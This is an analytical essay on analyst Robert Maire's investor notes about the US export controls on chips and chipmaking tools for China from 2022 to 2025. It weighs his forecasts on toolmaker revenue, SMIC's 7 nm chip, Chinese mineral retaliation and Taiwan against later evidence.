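# Robert Maire on the US chip export controls against China, 2022 to 2025

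## Robert Maire and the three rounds of export rules

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the fastest chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines that make advanced chips of any kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first rules on October 7, 2022, revised them on October 17, 2023, and extended them on December 2, 2024. Robert Maire, an analyst who had spent decades around the companies that build chipmaking machines, wrote notes for investors nearly every week as the rules came out, describing how he thought they would affect that industry.

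Maire is president of Semiconductor Advisors, a registered investment adviser that also consults for companies in the chip industry. According to The Wall Street Transcript, he covered chip equipment as an analyst at Morgan Stanley, moved to Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette in 1996 and later to Bear Stearns, and joined Needham in May 2004. He has degrees in electrical engineering and computer science. A rather promotional biography from SEMI, the chip equipment trade association, credits him with raising billions of dollars for companies that include the chip toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and ASML, whose shares he still writes about.

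In *Is ASML Immune from China Impact?*, Maire (2022) recalled working on the 1996 stock market listing of Cymer, a San Diego company whose light sources are now used in ASML's machines. In *Semiconductor China Syndrome Meltdown and Mayhem*, Maire (2022) said he worked on the listing of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, "over 20 years ago". The SEMI biography lists Cymer among his deals but not SMIC, so the SMIC claim rests on his word. He also wrote in October 2022 that he had been warning of a US-China conflict over chips for seven or eight years, which would mean since 2014 or 2015. SemiWiki, the industry website that republishes his notes, has at least some of the early ones. Maire (2019), in *China's chip making impact hits DRAM first*, discussed China's entry into memory chips, and Maire's *SMIC Blacklist puts ASML in Jam* (2020) covered the American decision to blacklist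 SMIC. He was clearly writing about the subject before most investors had to follow it, though these notes cover only part of the period he claims.

Maire's notes are short and written quickly. The one on the first rules appeared on SemiWiki six days after BIS announced them. It opens with a brief summary, continues under headings, and ends with a section called "The stocks". Notes from 2024 and 2025, including *SEMICON West AZ*, follow the same format. Investors read them to find out what will happen to orders and profits over the next few quarters, so when Maire calls a rule negative, he usually means negative for the toolmakers' shares, not for American security. He also wrote before licensing decisions could show how strictly BIS would apply the rules. He often discusses the rules together with the industry's downcycles, the periods when demand, prices and factory spending fall, which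 makes it hard to tell afterwards which moved a share price. His claims to have covered the industry longer than anyone else are partly advertising.

### How a chip factory depends on its toolmakers

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Deposition machines lay down a film of material, such as the cobalt or tungsten that fills the channels between parts of a circuit. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and etch machines then cut away the material that the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection and metrology machines check for defects and incorrect line widths. A wafer repeats these steps dozens of times, and an error at one step can ruin all the work before it.

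Lithography limits how fine a chip's lines can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and newer ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a much shorter wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, and China has never been allowed to buy one. A fab without EUV can still print finer lines than a single DUV exposure allows by patterning the same layer several times, but this method, called multi-patterning, is slower and more expensive.

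The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a node and names it in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means a more advanced process, though the number no longer matches any one dimension on the chip. Chips made on the newest nodes are called leading edge, and those made on older nodes, generally 28 nm and above, are called mature. Logic chips do the computing, and memory chips store data. DRAM is memory that holds what a computer is currently working on, and NAND is memory that keeps data when the power is off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data quickly.

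A few companies supply most of the machines. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the US are strong in deposition and etch, and KLA in inspection. ASML leads in lithography, and Tokyo Electron in Japan competes with the Americans in several steps. China had become a large customer by 2022. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That figure excludes what the same companies shipped from plants in other countries.

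Fabs still depend on their equipment suppliers after the sale. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a constant need for the supplier's staff on site to advise, troubleshoot and repair. CSIS expected that without them and their spare parts, an advanced fab might have to slow down or stop. Maire wrote that fabs would stop within a few weeks if foreign vendors withdrew their support, but he was writing about a Taiwan under Chinese occupation, where every foreign supplier would leave at once. A fab that loses only its American suppliers is in a less desperate position, and neither he nor CSIS offered data on how long one could keep running. The Bureau of Industry and Security also cited on-site staff in response to a concern about resale. When a member of the public worried that Chinese fabs might resell their machines to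 military producers, the agency replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that equipment exporters typically keep staff on site.

### October 7, 2022

Under export controls, a company needs a license, or government permission, to ship a controlled item. In the 2022 rules, BIS said it would review most license applications for China under a "presumption of denial", so requiring a license came close to a ban.

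According to CSIS, an AI chip needed a license if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition targeted chips for data centers, where thousands of processors work together, and exempted powerful chips for video games.

Tools fell under two separate controls. BIS drew up a list of advanced machines that needed a license for any destination in China. It then added a control that depended on the customer: nearly anything under American jurisdiction, old machines and spare parts included, needed a license if the exporter knew that it would help make chips at a fab above certain thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set them as follows:

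- logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below, where the transistors are no longer flat (the older raised-fin design is FinFET, its successor GAAFET);
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, the half-pitch being half the distance between repeating lines;
- NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells.

Chinese-owned fabs above these lines faced the presumption of denial, while BIS would judge foreign-owned fabs in China case by case. The customer-based control matters a good deal to toolmakers because it also restricts sales of machines that are not on the list. They could still sell an older, unlisted etch machine to a Chinese fab making 28 nm chips, if no other restriction applied to the buyer, but not to a fab making 14 nm chips.

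The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted "US persons", which includes American companies, as well as American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. They now needed a license to support advanced chip production in China, even with goods outside American jurisdiction. The legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), counts shipping such goods, arranging their shipment and servicing them as support. An American engineer therefore needed a license to maintain a foreign-made machine at an advanced chip fab in China. Earlier controls of this type applied only if the person knew of a forbidden end use, but BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made this too hard to know.

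Another requirement covered parts bound for Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools. BIS relied on foreign direct product rules, which extend American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. It wrote two new ones, for advanced chips and for supercomputers, and widened an older one to cover 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, its list of organizations that may not receive controlled goods without a license. The tool restrictions took effect on October 7, the limit on US persons on October 12 and the chip rules on October 21.

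BIS gave military reasons for the rules. It wanted to restrict China's access to computing power for nuclear weapons work, missile design, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance, and it added that China's ability to make such chips at home would run against American interests. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), officials gave a broader aim at a briefing on October 13, when they tied the rules to then national security advisor Jake Sullivan's phrase "maintain as large of a lead as possible". By CSIS's account, the older policy had been to stay two nodes ahead of China, while the new one tried to push China's industry back below the level it had already reached. BIS later maintained that it had used a "scalpel approach", but the rule's text supports CSIS's account. SMIC was by then making 14 nm chips in volume, and the rule required licenses for spare parts for production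 lines that were already running, which went beyond holding China at its current level.

### October 17, 2023

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had meanwhile adapted its products to the first threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sold versions of its best processors for China, the A800 and H800, whose links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The 2022 rule covered only chips with both high speed and fast links, so the slower links were enough to exempt them.

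The revision dropped the link speed criterion. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a chip needed a license if it passed either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly the processing power per square millimeter of chip. The density threshold was meant to prevent another workaround. Exporters of certain chips just below the thresholds had to notify the government, which would take up to 25 days to decide whether a sale needed a license. The bureau also required licenses for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, to stop Chinese firms from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

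BIS controlled more types of chipmaking tool and extended the license requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under arms embargo. For one class of DUV lithography machine, it cut the permitted share of American content to zero, so even a minor American part could bring a machine from abroad under US control. It narrowed the limit on US persons in one respect so that Americans could keep working for companies from closely allied countries. It also added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 names in all, to the Entity List. The chip rule took effect on November 16 and most of the tool rule a day later.

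The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its aim was to keep the 2022 controls effective and close their loopholes, again citing military uses. Many industry commenters on the first rules shared its goals but warned that if allies did not adopt similar controls, foreign companies would "design out" American parts, which would weaken US suppliers without stopping China. BIS replied that it had adjusted the rules to limit that danger, partly by considering in license reviews whether a buyer could replace the American item with a foreign one. It also argued that the security concerns were too urgent to wait for a formal international agreement.

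### December 2, 2024

The third round was mostly about manufacturing. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, covering nearly every step in a fab, including etch, deposition, lithography, inspection and cleaning. It also controlled three types of software, including programs that let less advanced machines produce advanced chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was controlled for the first time because large AI models need its capacity and speed. The controls applied to HBM made in the US and, through the foreign direct product rule of 2022, to HBM made abroad.

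BIS added 140 names to the Entity List, including fabs, Chinese toolmakers and investment companies. It also issued two new foreign direct product rules to address a gap it had found in its earlier work, which was that Chinese buyers were still purchasing tools from outside the US that relied on American technology. One rule covers specified foreign-made tools bound for China, Macau or other countries under arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment, but only in transactions involving certain organizations on the Entity List, 16 of them by the Congressional Research Service's count.

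Both rules reach foreign chipmaking tools through the chips inside them. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that American tools are so common in fabs that any chip can be presumed to have passed through at least one. Practically every modern chipmaking machine contains chips, so a foreign tool can fall under American control even if its maker bought nothing else from the US. The rules largely exempt shipments from listed countries that can impose their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, so ASML and Tokyo Electron answered mainly to their own governments. The new rules took effect immediately, but companies had until December 31 to comply with many of them.

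This time BIS named two objectives, to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a Chinese chip industry able to do without foreign suppliers. The 2022 rules had already touched on the second objective by restricting parts for Chinese toolmakers, but BIS did not list it separately when it announced the first two rounds.

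## What Maire expected from the rules of October 2022

Maire wrote about the first rules in notes of October 13, 16, 21 and 27, 2022. In the earliest, he made two claims that are hard to reconcile. In the opening summary, he called the rules a "100 page nuke" dropped on the industry, then compared cutting China off from chipmaking tools to an oil embargo, only worse. A few paragraphs later, he wrote that the government was only formalizing a gap that already existed, and that investors were wrong to treat this as an earthquake.

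### Two nodes behind

The milder claim rests on history. When Maire worked on SMIC's stock market listing, American licensing kept China two nodes behind the leading edge, a policy known as N-2. He wrote that the restriction had faded but market forces had still kept China at least two nodes behind. If so, a rule that stopped China at 14 nm would forbid little that Chinese companies could do.

There is some evidence for this. Intel began mass-producing 14 nm chips in 2014, and according to CSIS, SMIC did so only in 2022. Washington had also begun to set a limit at 14 nm before October. In *KLAC same triple threat headwinds*, a note from August 2022, Maire mentioned that KLA had received a government "notice" about China and 14 nm.

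Under a limit set two nodes behind the leading edge, China may have a more advanced process each time the leading edge advances. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* (2023) reported that the Biden administration meant to keep the threshold fixed at 14 nm instead, so that China would fall further behind every year. According to CSIS, the rules broke with 25 years of policy in another way by restricting sales to China as a whole, where earlier controls had singled out military uses and users.

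Maire's argument also fits logic chips much better than memory. YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND, was not two nodes behind in any way that mattered to its customers. It was already producing chips with 128 layers, the new threshold, and Apple had been considering it as a supplier for iPhones sold in China.

Maire described China's position in logic chips fairly, but he was wrong about how much the rules changed. Applied Materials calculated its expected loss by adding up the orders it already held from affected Chinese customers, which came to as much as $2.5 billion for a single year. If the rules had only formalized a gap that already existed, the toolmakers would have had few sales to lose.

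His two claims are compatible only if BIS applied the rules leniently enough to avoid the embargo they permitted. Maire thought nobody could know yet whether BIS would be that lenient.

### "A very fuzzy line"

His reason was that 14 nm is "a very fuzzy line", because few tools are specific to one node. Apart from lithography machines, a 14 nm fab uses tools, some designed decades ago, that work just as well in a fab making much older chips. BIS could restrict lithography alone, add the other machines that form the circuit lines, or also include inspection and metrology, which would hurt KLA too.

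Maire said the effect of the rules could range from almost nothing to a virtual ban on selling to China's chip industry, and would obviously fall somewhere in between. Companies would find out only as BIS approved or denied their license applications, which would take months. He added that Washington might become more or less strict depending on China's reaction.

Maire made the rules sound vaguer than they were. The customer-based control covered much more than lithography, and CSIS read it that October as including inspection and metrology machines. It was still unclear which customers counted as advanced enough to fall under it and which exceptions BIS would grant.

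Waiting for the licensing decisions was good advice on those points. In November 2022 Applied's chief financial officer, Brice Hill, said the company hoped to recover $500 million to $1 billion of its expected loss, according to MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Q4 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Some customers might show that their technology fell within the limits, and others might change their plans to stay below them. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials* (2022) speculated that SMIC could develop a 17 nm process, or that YMTC could make chips with fewer layers, though either would be slow and expensive.

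The government also relaxed the limits slightly. In April 2023 Lam Research told investors that a clarification of the October rule let it ship some tools it had assumed were barred (AllMind AI, *LRCX Q3 2023 Earnings Call*). By November 2023 Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, judged American licensing of chipmaking tools "surprisingly loose" and the damage to China's advanced chipmaking smaller than people had first expected. Maire's forecast ranged from nothing to a near-total ban, so almost any outcome would have fit it. His narrower point, that the licenses would matter more than the hundred pages of rules, was more useful.

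He also thought that chip shares had fallen so far more because of uncertainty than because of the expected losses. Applied's share price in November is weak evidence for this. It rose more than 2% in extended trading when the company estimated its loss at up to $2.5 billion, according to the Taipei Times (2022). But Applied also announced record quarterly sales that day, which may explain the rise.

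### Fabs without parts and service

Maire expected the rules to hurt Chinese fabs by cutting off support for the machines they already owned. His precedent was Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed DRAM maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2018. In *Chip Train Wreck Worsens* (2022), Maire recalled that American suppliers left overnight and the fab stopped for lack of support. He expected the fabs hit by the new rules to try to keep going, but to "start to unravel" very quickly without spare parts, service and upgrades.

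The suppliers did leave at first. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said on October 19 that the company had stopped shipments and support where the rules required it (TechNode, 2022). CSIS expected much the same result as Maire did, and thought Washington was trying to put SMIC's 14 nm line and YMTC's most advanced fabs out of business.

Jinhua was a poor model for SMIC, though. It was a newcomer that had not reached volume production, whereas SMIC had working lines, experienced engineers and four years of warning. The warning came in April 2018, when Washington cut the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE off from American chips and nearly bankrupted it. CSIS found that Chinese companies then began to stockpile chips and tools far beyond their needs, and that foreign executives called these orders "non-market demand". If Fuller is right about licensing, the Chinese fabs also lost their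 American suppliers less completely than Jinhua had. SMIC was still making advanced chips in 2023, so the quick collapse did not come, but the loose licensing kept this from being a clean test of Maire's mechanism on a large, well-stocked fab.

Maire also saw a perverse benefit, since the world had too many chips in late 2022 and an embargo that reduced Chinese output would help clear the glut. Foreign owners of fabs in China, including TSMC, had received a one-year reprieve from the restrictions on equipment and parts, but Maire thought they should consider whether to leave before things got worse.

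Maire's notes of October 13, 16 and 21 hardly discuss chips for AI, the stated reason for much of the policy. He mentioned advanced processors once, to point out that a supercomputer also needs many ordinary chips and that BIS could therefore apply the rules very broadly. CSIS gave two of its four main headings to AI chips and the software for designing them. The omission is understandable because Maire's readers owned shares in toolmakers, but from his notes alone they would have thought the rules were about factories.

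### What the toolmakers lost

By October 16 the toolmakers also faced spending cuts by their customers. Micron and Intel had already announced cuts when TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, reported a good quarter but cut its spending on factories and equipment. Maire called TSMC the toolmakers' largest customer. He predicted that toolmakers would lower their projections for the December quarter, with revenue cuts of "20% or so" in some cases, and that 2023 would be a down year.

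Four days earlier, Applied Materials (2022) had published its first estimate, which was that the rules would cost it about $400 million in sales in the quarter ending October 30, or 6% of the $6.65 billion it had planned to sell. It lowered its sales forecast by only $250 million because parts were arriving faster than before. The rules actually cost it about $280 million, and sales reached a record of nearly $6.75 billion, more than it had originally planned. For the quarter ending in January, Applied expected to lose $490 million in sales to the rules but still sell $6.7 billion. In *AMAT- Flat is better than down* (2023), Maire reported that business had indeed stayed level.

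Lam, which sells more to memory makers, estimated that the rules would cut its 2023 sales by $2 billion to $2.5 billion, or 10 to 12% of its annual sales at the autumn 2022 rate. It forecast sales of about $5.1 billion for the December quarter, the same as the quarter before, and its chief financial officer, Doug Bettinger, said the figure would have been "decently higher" without the rules, according to Tech Wire Asia (2022). Actual sales for the December quarter were $5.28 billion.

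So neither company made the 20% cut in the December quarter, and Maire described KLA's forecast for that quarter as strong. The fall came one quarter later, mainly at Lam. In *Lam chops guidance, outlook, headcount* (2023), Maire reported that the company expected sales of only $3.8 billion for the March quarter, 28% less than in the December quarter, and was laying off 1,300 employees and 700 temporary and contract workers. He also pointed out that about $700 million of Lam's December-quarter sales came from machines that it had delivered earlier with parts missing and could now count as complete. Without them, sales would have been $4.58 billion, around 10% below the September quarter, or about half the drop he had forecast.

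Most of the fall from Lam's December-quarter sales to its March-quarter forecast must have had a cause other than the rules. The forecast was nearly $1.5 billion lower, and the rules had already been in force throughout the December quarter. Lam told investors in January that the rules had cut China's share of its revenue from 30% to 24%, according to MarketBeat. On sales of a little over $5 billion, that is a loss of roughly $250 million in the quarter. Lam's estimate for all of 2023 works out at a loss of $500 million to $625 million a quarter.

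That cause was a collapse in memory prices, which led memory makers to cut their tool purchases. SemiAnalysis, a chip research newsletter, quoted a statement from Micron that it planned to cut its spending on chipmaking equipment by nearly half. By April 2023, Lam expected spending on memory tools across the industry to fall by about 50% for the year.

The industry totals also make clear that the downcycle did more damage than the BIS rules. In October 2022 Lam put that year's worldwide spending on chipmaking tools in the low $90 billions, according to AllMind AI's *LRCX Q1 2023 Earnings Call*, and expected it to fall by more than 20% in 2023, or at least $18 billion, including the effect of the China rules. Applied and Lam's combined worst-case losses from the rules were $5 billion, a little over a quarter of that drop. This share is rough because other toolmakers lost sales too.

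TSMC's cut is harder to isolate. Vaux reported in *It's Going to be a Cold and Rainy Spring* that the company trimmed its business outlook in the spring of 2023 but left its planned investment for the year at $32 billion to $36 billion. At KLA, Taiwan's share of revenue fell from 26% to 20% in the March quarter. In *March 2023 Quarter Financials and Analyst Call*, a summary on a Motley Fool forum, an investor guessed that TSMC caused the drop.

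Maire did not always separate these causes. In the headline of his October 27 note, *LRCX down from here*, he attributed a fall of more than 20% in 2023 to "China and Downcycle". By the end of January he was calling memory "the culprit as expected", which was fair, since he had been negative on chip shares for more than nine months before the rules came out. He was also right that 2023 would be a down year, although it was milder than Lam had feared. Tool spending that year was in the low $80 billions, according to *Lam Research December Quarter 2023 Results*, another forum summary, partly because Chinese fabs bought so many older tools.

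Maire had ranked the American chip equipment makers by their exposure to memory, and thought Lam was in the most danger, followed by Applied and then KLA. Lam was hit hardest, as he expected. But Applied held steady because of demand for tools that make mature chips, while KLA's memory business shrank by more than two-thirds in half a year. Maire soon wrote that KLA's sales would "drift down" through 2023.

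### ASML and the other buyers

Maire thought the rules would barely affect ASML, and in his note of October 21 he estimated that they would reduce its business by 5% or less in 2023. He gave two reasons. The Netherlands had never let ASML ship EUV machines to China, so most of what it sold there was for making chips above 14 nm. ASML was also sold out, with €38 billion of orders waiting, so other customers would "happily snap up" any machine that China could not take.

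The argument about other buyers was sound, but it also held for Applied Materials, which ended October 2022 with a record $19 billion of unfilled orders and could not get enough parts to meet demand. Hill told analysts that he expected other customers to take any equipment that the affected Chinese customers gave up. Maire soon noticed this, and in his notes on KLA of October 30 and on Applied of November 21 he credited the backlog with reducing the impact of the rules.

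ASML's immunity was politically vulnerable, and Maire recognized part of the risk. The company's machines contain few American parts, but the American light source is among the most critical, which gave Washington leverage over ASML. Washington ultimately worked through the Dutch government instead. By February 1, 2023, Maire was writing that the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict some tools, and that the agreement would go beyond the leading edge and do more harm.

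ASML still did well. In January 2023 Maire called China a "non issue" for the company, but nine months later he described China's share of its business as "huge". He had expected other customers to take the machines that China could not buy. His forecast for ASML's sales held up, but partly for a reason he had not given, which was that China was one of the most eager buyers of the machines still open to it.

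### Retaliation and Taiwan

Maire ended his discussion of the rules in the October 16 note by warning that China could retaliate. It could cut off rare earths, a group of metals that he said go into car batteries and the coatings inside deposition and etch chambers. Other countries have deposits, he said, but low Chinese prices had driven their mines out of business, and reopening them would take a very long time. China could also stop exporting sub-assemblies, the finished units that go into larger machines. His example was Advanced Energy, an American company that made power supplies in China for chipmaking tools. Without them, he thought, a big part of Applied's and Lam's business in other countries would shut down.

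China's first response was mild. It criticized the rules, filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization and reportedly considered new subsidies of more than 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion). CSIS said the response was mild because China had already begun its real response, a drive to do without American technology, after the ZTE affair in 2018.

China then restricted mineral exports in steps, which CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* (2024) traces. It required licenses for gallium and germanium from the summer of 2023, tightened its controls on graphite after the United States revised its rules that October, and restricted antimony in 2024. On December 3, 2024, a day after the third round of American rules, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. None of these minerals is a rare earth. CSIS thought the ban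 largely symbolic, because no Chinese gallium or germanium had reached the United States in the previous year. The earlier limits on antimony had hurt more, as China's shipments fell by 97% and the price rose by 200%.

In April 2025, two and a half years after Maire's warning, China began to require export licenses for seven rare earths, including yttrium, whose oxide coats the inside of etch chambers. President Trump had announced worldwide tariffs two days earlier, so the chip rules were at most part of the reason. In October 2025 China added five more elements and extended its controls to foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign goods made with American technology.

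China suspended the October measures after a deal between Presidents Trump and Xi, and on November 9, 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licensing of April 2025 remains in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27, 2027, except for American military users, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the Global Times, a state newspaper. Maire correctly predicted the weapon China would use, though China used others first. None of these measures covers the power supplies and other sub-assemblies that he considered just as important.

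Maire was calmer about Taiwan. He thought the rules changed nothing there, although some people feared that a China cut off from the best chips would have less to lose if a war destroyed TSMC's fabs. China already knew, he argued, that an invasion would ruin the fabs and make for "a very hollow victory", and he wrote that it had no choice but to win Taiwan over peacefully. This assumes that China wants the island mainly for its fabs, which is doubtful, since China's claim to Taiwan is older than the chip industry. Maire sounded less certain by February 2023, when he wrote that China might take decades to catch up "or invade Taiwan tomorrow". As of early December 2026, China has not invaded.

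## The revision of October 2023 and his argument that the controls backfired

Maire began 2023 expecting the controls to work. On January 27 Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, according to a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). Five days later Maire wrote on SemiWiki that the coalition was likely "a very effective way to shut China out of advanced semiconductor manufacturing". The three countries made most of the world's chipmaking tools, and he thought China would need decades to copy them. China might imitate some deposition and etch machines, but it had no source for lenses like those from Zeiss and Nikon or for the millions of lines of code in a KLA inspection machine.

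By November he was arguing that the controls had made China's chip industry bigger and stronger. In the meantime, SMIC had made a chip that many people thought it could not make, and Chinese fabs had bought more tools than ever before.

### Waiting for a tighter embargo

Early press reports suggested that the allies would restrict immersion lithography, an advanced form of DUV that puts water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. Maire reasoned that without immersion machines, Chinese fabs could not use multi-patterning to make up for their lack of EUV and would fall back to about 28 nm. The agreement seems to have been narrower. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* and Silicon UK's *Japan Joins US, Netherlands, In Chip Export Restrictions To China* both put the threshold at about 14 nm.

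Maire told investors in February that tool sales to China "might not ever recover", but this proved wrong within the year. China's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from $22.35 billion in 2022 to $35.51 billion in 2023, the highest figure in a series that starts in 2008, according to the Federal Reserve (2025).

He was more skeptical in his March 15 note on SemiWiki. Bloomberg had reported that Washington might double the number of tools that needed a license, perhaps by April 1, and Maire suggested doubling the losses the toolmakers had announced. BIS did not revise its rules until October. He also doubted that denying China EUV would hold it at 14 nm, because a determined fab could use multi-patterning to make at least a few working chips at smaller nodes, as SMIC showed six months later.

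He also worried that toolmakers had too much say over which of their machines the rules covered. A company might relabel a machine, understate what it could do, or switch off a feature in software and later sell the customer a way to turn it back on. He compared this to Tesla selling cars with identical batteries but different software limits on their range. He was suspicious of Applied's hope of recovering part of its expected $2.5 billion loss by working with customers, but he offered no evidence that Applied or any other company had done any of this.

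As a remedy, Maire proposed selling China only tools for 200 mm wafers, the older and smaller size, because no inspector could confuse them with tools for 300 mm wafers. ASML never made an immersion machine for 200 mm wafers, so he expected China to get stuck at about 90 nm. This policy would have been easy to enforce, as he said, but much harsher, since it would have blocked new production of 28 nm and other mature chips that BIS had chosen not to restrict.

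### Micron and the charge of hypocrisy

In May 2023 China banned products of Micron, the American memory maker, from its critical infrastructure. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* treats the ban as a result of the 2022 rules. Maire urged Washington to retaliate against Chinese chips, but he thought investors were too worried about Micron. He compared memory to petroleum, a commodity whose sellers can find other buyers when one country turns them away. Lee, Pitas and colleagues (2023) reported in *China's Micron ban revives US trade tensions, fuels Asian chip rally* that the brokerage Bernstein also expected little damage, about 2% of Micron's sales, although China and Hong Kong accounted for 16% of them. Bernstein reasoned instead that Micron sold relatively little to the business and cloud servers that the ban was likely to affect.

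In the same note, Maire accused the toolmakers of "duplicitous behavior" for seeking money under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes US chip manufacturing, while moving jobs to Asia. He later said Applied was building a larger facility in Singapore than the one it planned in California. Lam was moving more than a third of its manufacturing to Malaysia, according to SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research Is Outsourcing More Than 1/3 Of Their Manufacturing To Malaysia*.

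The moves were real, but it is less clear that they were hypocritical. SemiAnalysis thought Lam wanted higher profit margins and blamed American policy on tax, education and manufacturing for making Malaysia more attractive. If that is right, a subsidy might persuade a company like Lam to stay. Maire's complaint would be stronger if he had shown that the companies meant to take the money and leave anyway.

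### A 7 nm chip without EUV

In September 2023 the Chinese technology company Huawei was selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. In *Has U.S. already lost Chip war to China?*, Maire (2023) explained why this should not have surprised anyone. When chipmakers began developing 7 nm processes in about 2013, they did not know whether EUV would be ready, so TSMC, Intel and Samsung also worked on a version using multi-patterning with older machines. Many engineers had since left TSMC for SMIC and presumably took what they knew with them. SMIC could use the method that the others had developed as a backup.

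Multi-patterning shifts some of the work from lithography to other machines. Each extra pattern needs more deposition, more etching and more inspection to find misaligned layers. Maire argued that SMIC could not have made the chip without advanced tools of these kinds, many of which Applied, Lam and KLA were still shipping to China. He took the chip as proof that the controls were "very porous". Nobody outside SMIC knew its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

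The chip proved that SMIC had the tools, but not that it had obtained them after October 2022. SMIC bought 180 machines from Applied alone between 2016 and 2020, for about $1.4 billion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), and many of them are still running. With that much equipment, SMIC could have developed a 7 nm process even under a fully enforced ban on new tools, at least until it ran short of spare parts.

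The same objection applies to a case Maire took up two months later. Maire (2023), in *AMAT- Facing Criminal Charges for China Exports*, discussed a Reuters report that prosecutors were investigating whether Applied had sent machines to SMIC through South Korea without licenses. His title overstated the report, which described an investigation and not charges, but the 2026 order supports the substance of his account. It lists 56 alleged violations involving about $126 million of equipment for ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Applied partly built the equipment in Massachusetts, finished it in South Korea and shipped it to SMIC from there. Maire cited the case as more evidence that the China sanctions leaked. But all 56 alleged violations date from November 2020 to July 2022, so they concern the earlier restrictions on SMIC and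 not the rules of October 2022.

Maire also concluded from the chip that if Washington's goal was to keep China out of 5G and AI, "we have already lost the war". He put SMIC about five years behind TSMC and expected it to reach 5 nm, at a high cost and with low yields, which would take China "firmly into AI applications". The evidence on 5 nm is mixed. Hutcheson (2025) ran a headline in *The Chip Insider* that Huawei had announced 5 nm, but the 2026 order still describes SMIC's processes as running from 350 nm to 7 nm.

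Eight days earlier, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, calling it "abundantly clear" that the controls were failing. Their newsletter, SemiAnalysis, later published a more mixed assessment, *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, which describes loopholes that Chinese companies "routinely exploited" but also says that the rules slowed China's progress and left it with far fewer of Nvidia's H100 processors than it wanted. Huawei had obtained thousands of leading-edge wafers from TSMC by ordering through other Chinese companies. It would have had little reason to do this if SMIC could have made enough good chips in China. Maire did not address the gap between producing a 7 nm phone chip and supplying a country's AI industry.

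This also weakens his argument about Taiwan in the same note. He had earlier called a Chinese conquest of the island a hollow victory because the fabs would not survive it. Now he thought the fabs' vulnerability might favor China. He argued that China was already cut off from TSMC, so it could destroy the fabs with a few missiles and lose little, while the United States would lose its main source of advanced chips. But Chinese companies were not cut off from TSMC if Huawei could still get wafers there.

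### The October revision and the rush for tools

Maire does not appear to have written a note on the October 17 revision itself. He mentioned on October 9 that China was "pre-empting more sanctions", and after the rule came out, he discussed China mainly through the toolmakers' quarterly results.

The toolmakers thought the revision would change little. ASML's *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) said the company understood that the rules would apply to a limited number of advanced fabs. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, told analysts the next day that "nothing new came from the regulations", as JW Insights reported. He said this was partly because the earlier rules had already restricted Lam a good deal. He expected China to provide nearly half of Lam's revenue again in the December quarter, but the share was 40%, according to Maire's notes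 of early 2024.

Maire reported that China accounted for 48% of Lam's business, 46% of ASML's and 43% of KLA's in the September quarter. China's share of ASML's business had been only 24% one quarter earlier, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Maire expected a similar figure at Applied to those he reported for September, and by early 2024 it was 45%. He wrote on SemiWiki that Lam's dependence on China was "a huge risk" because Washington might add more sanctions.

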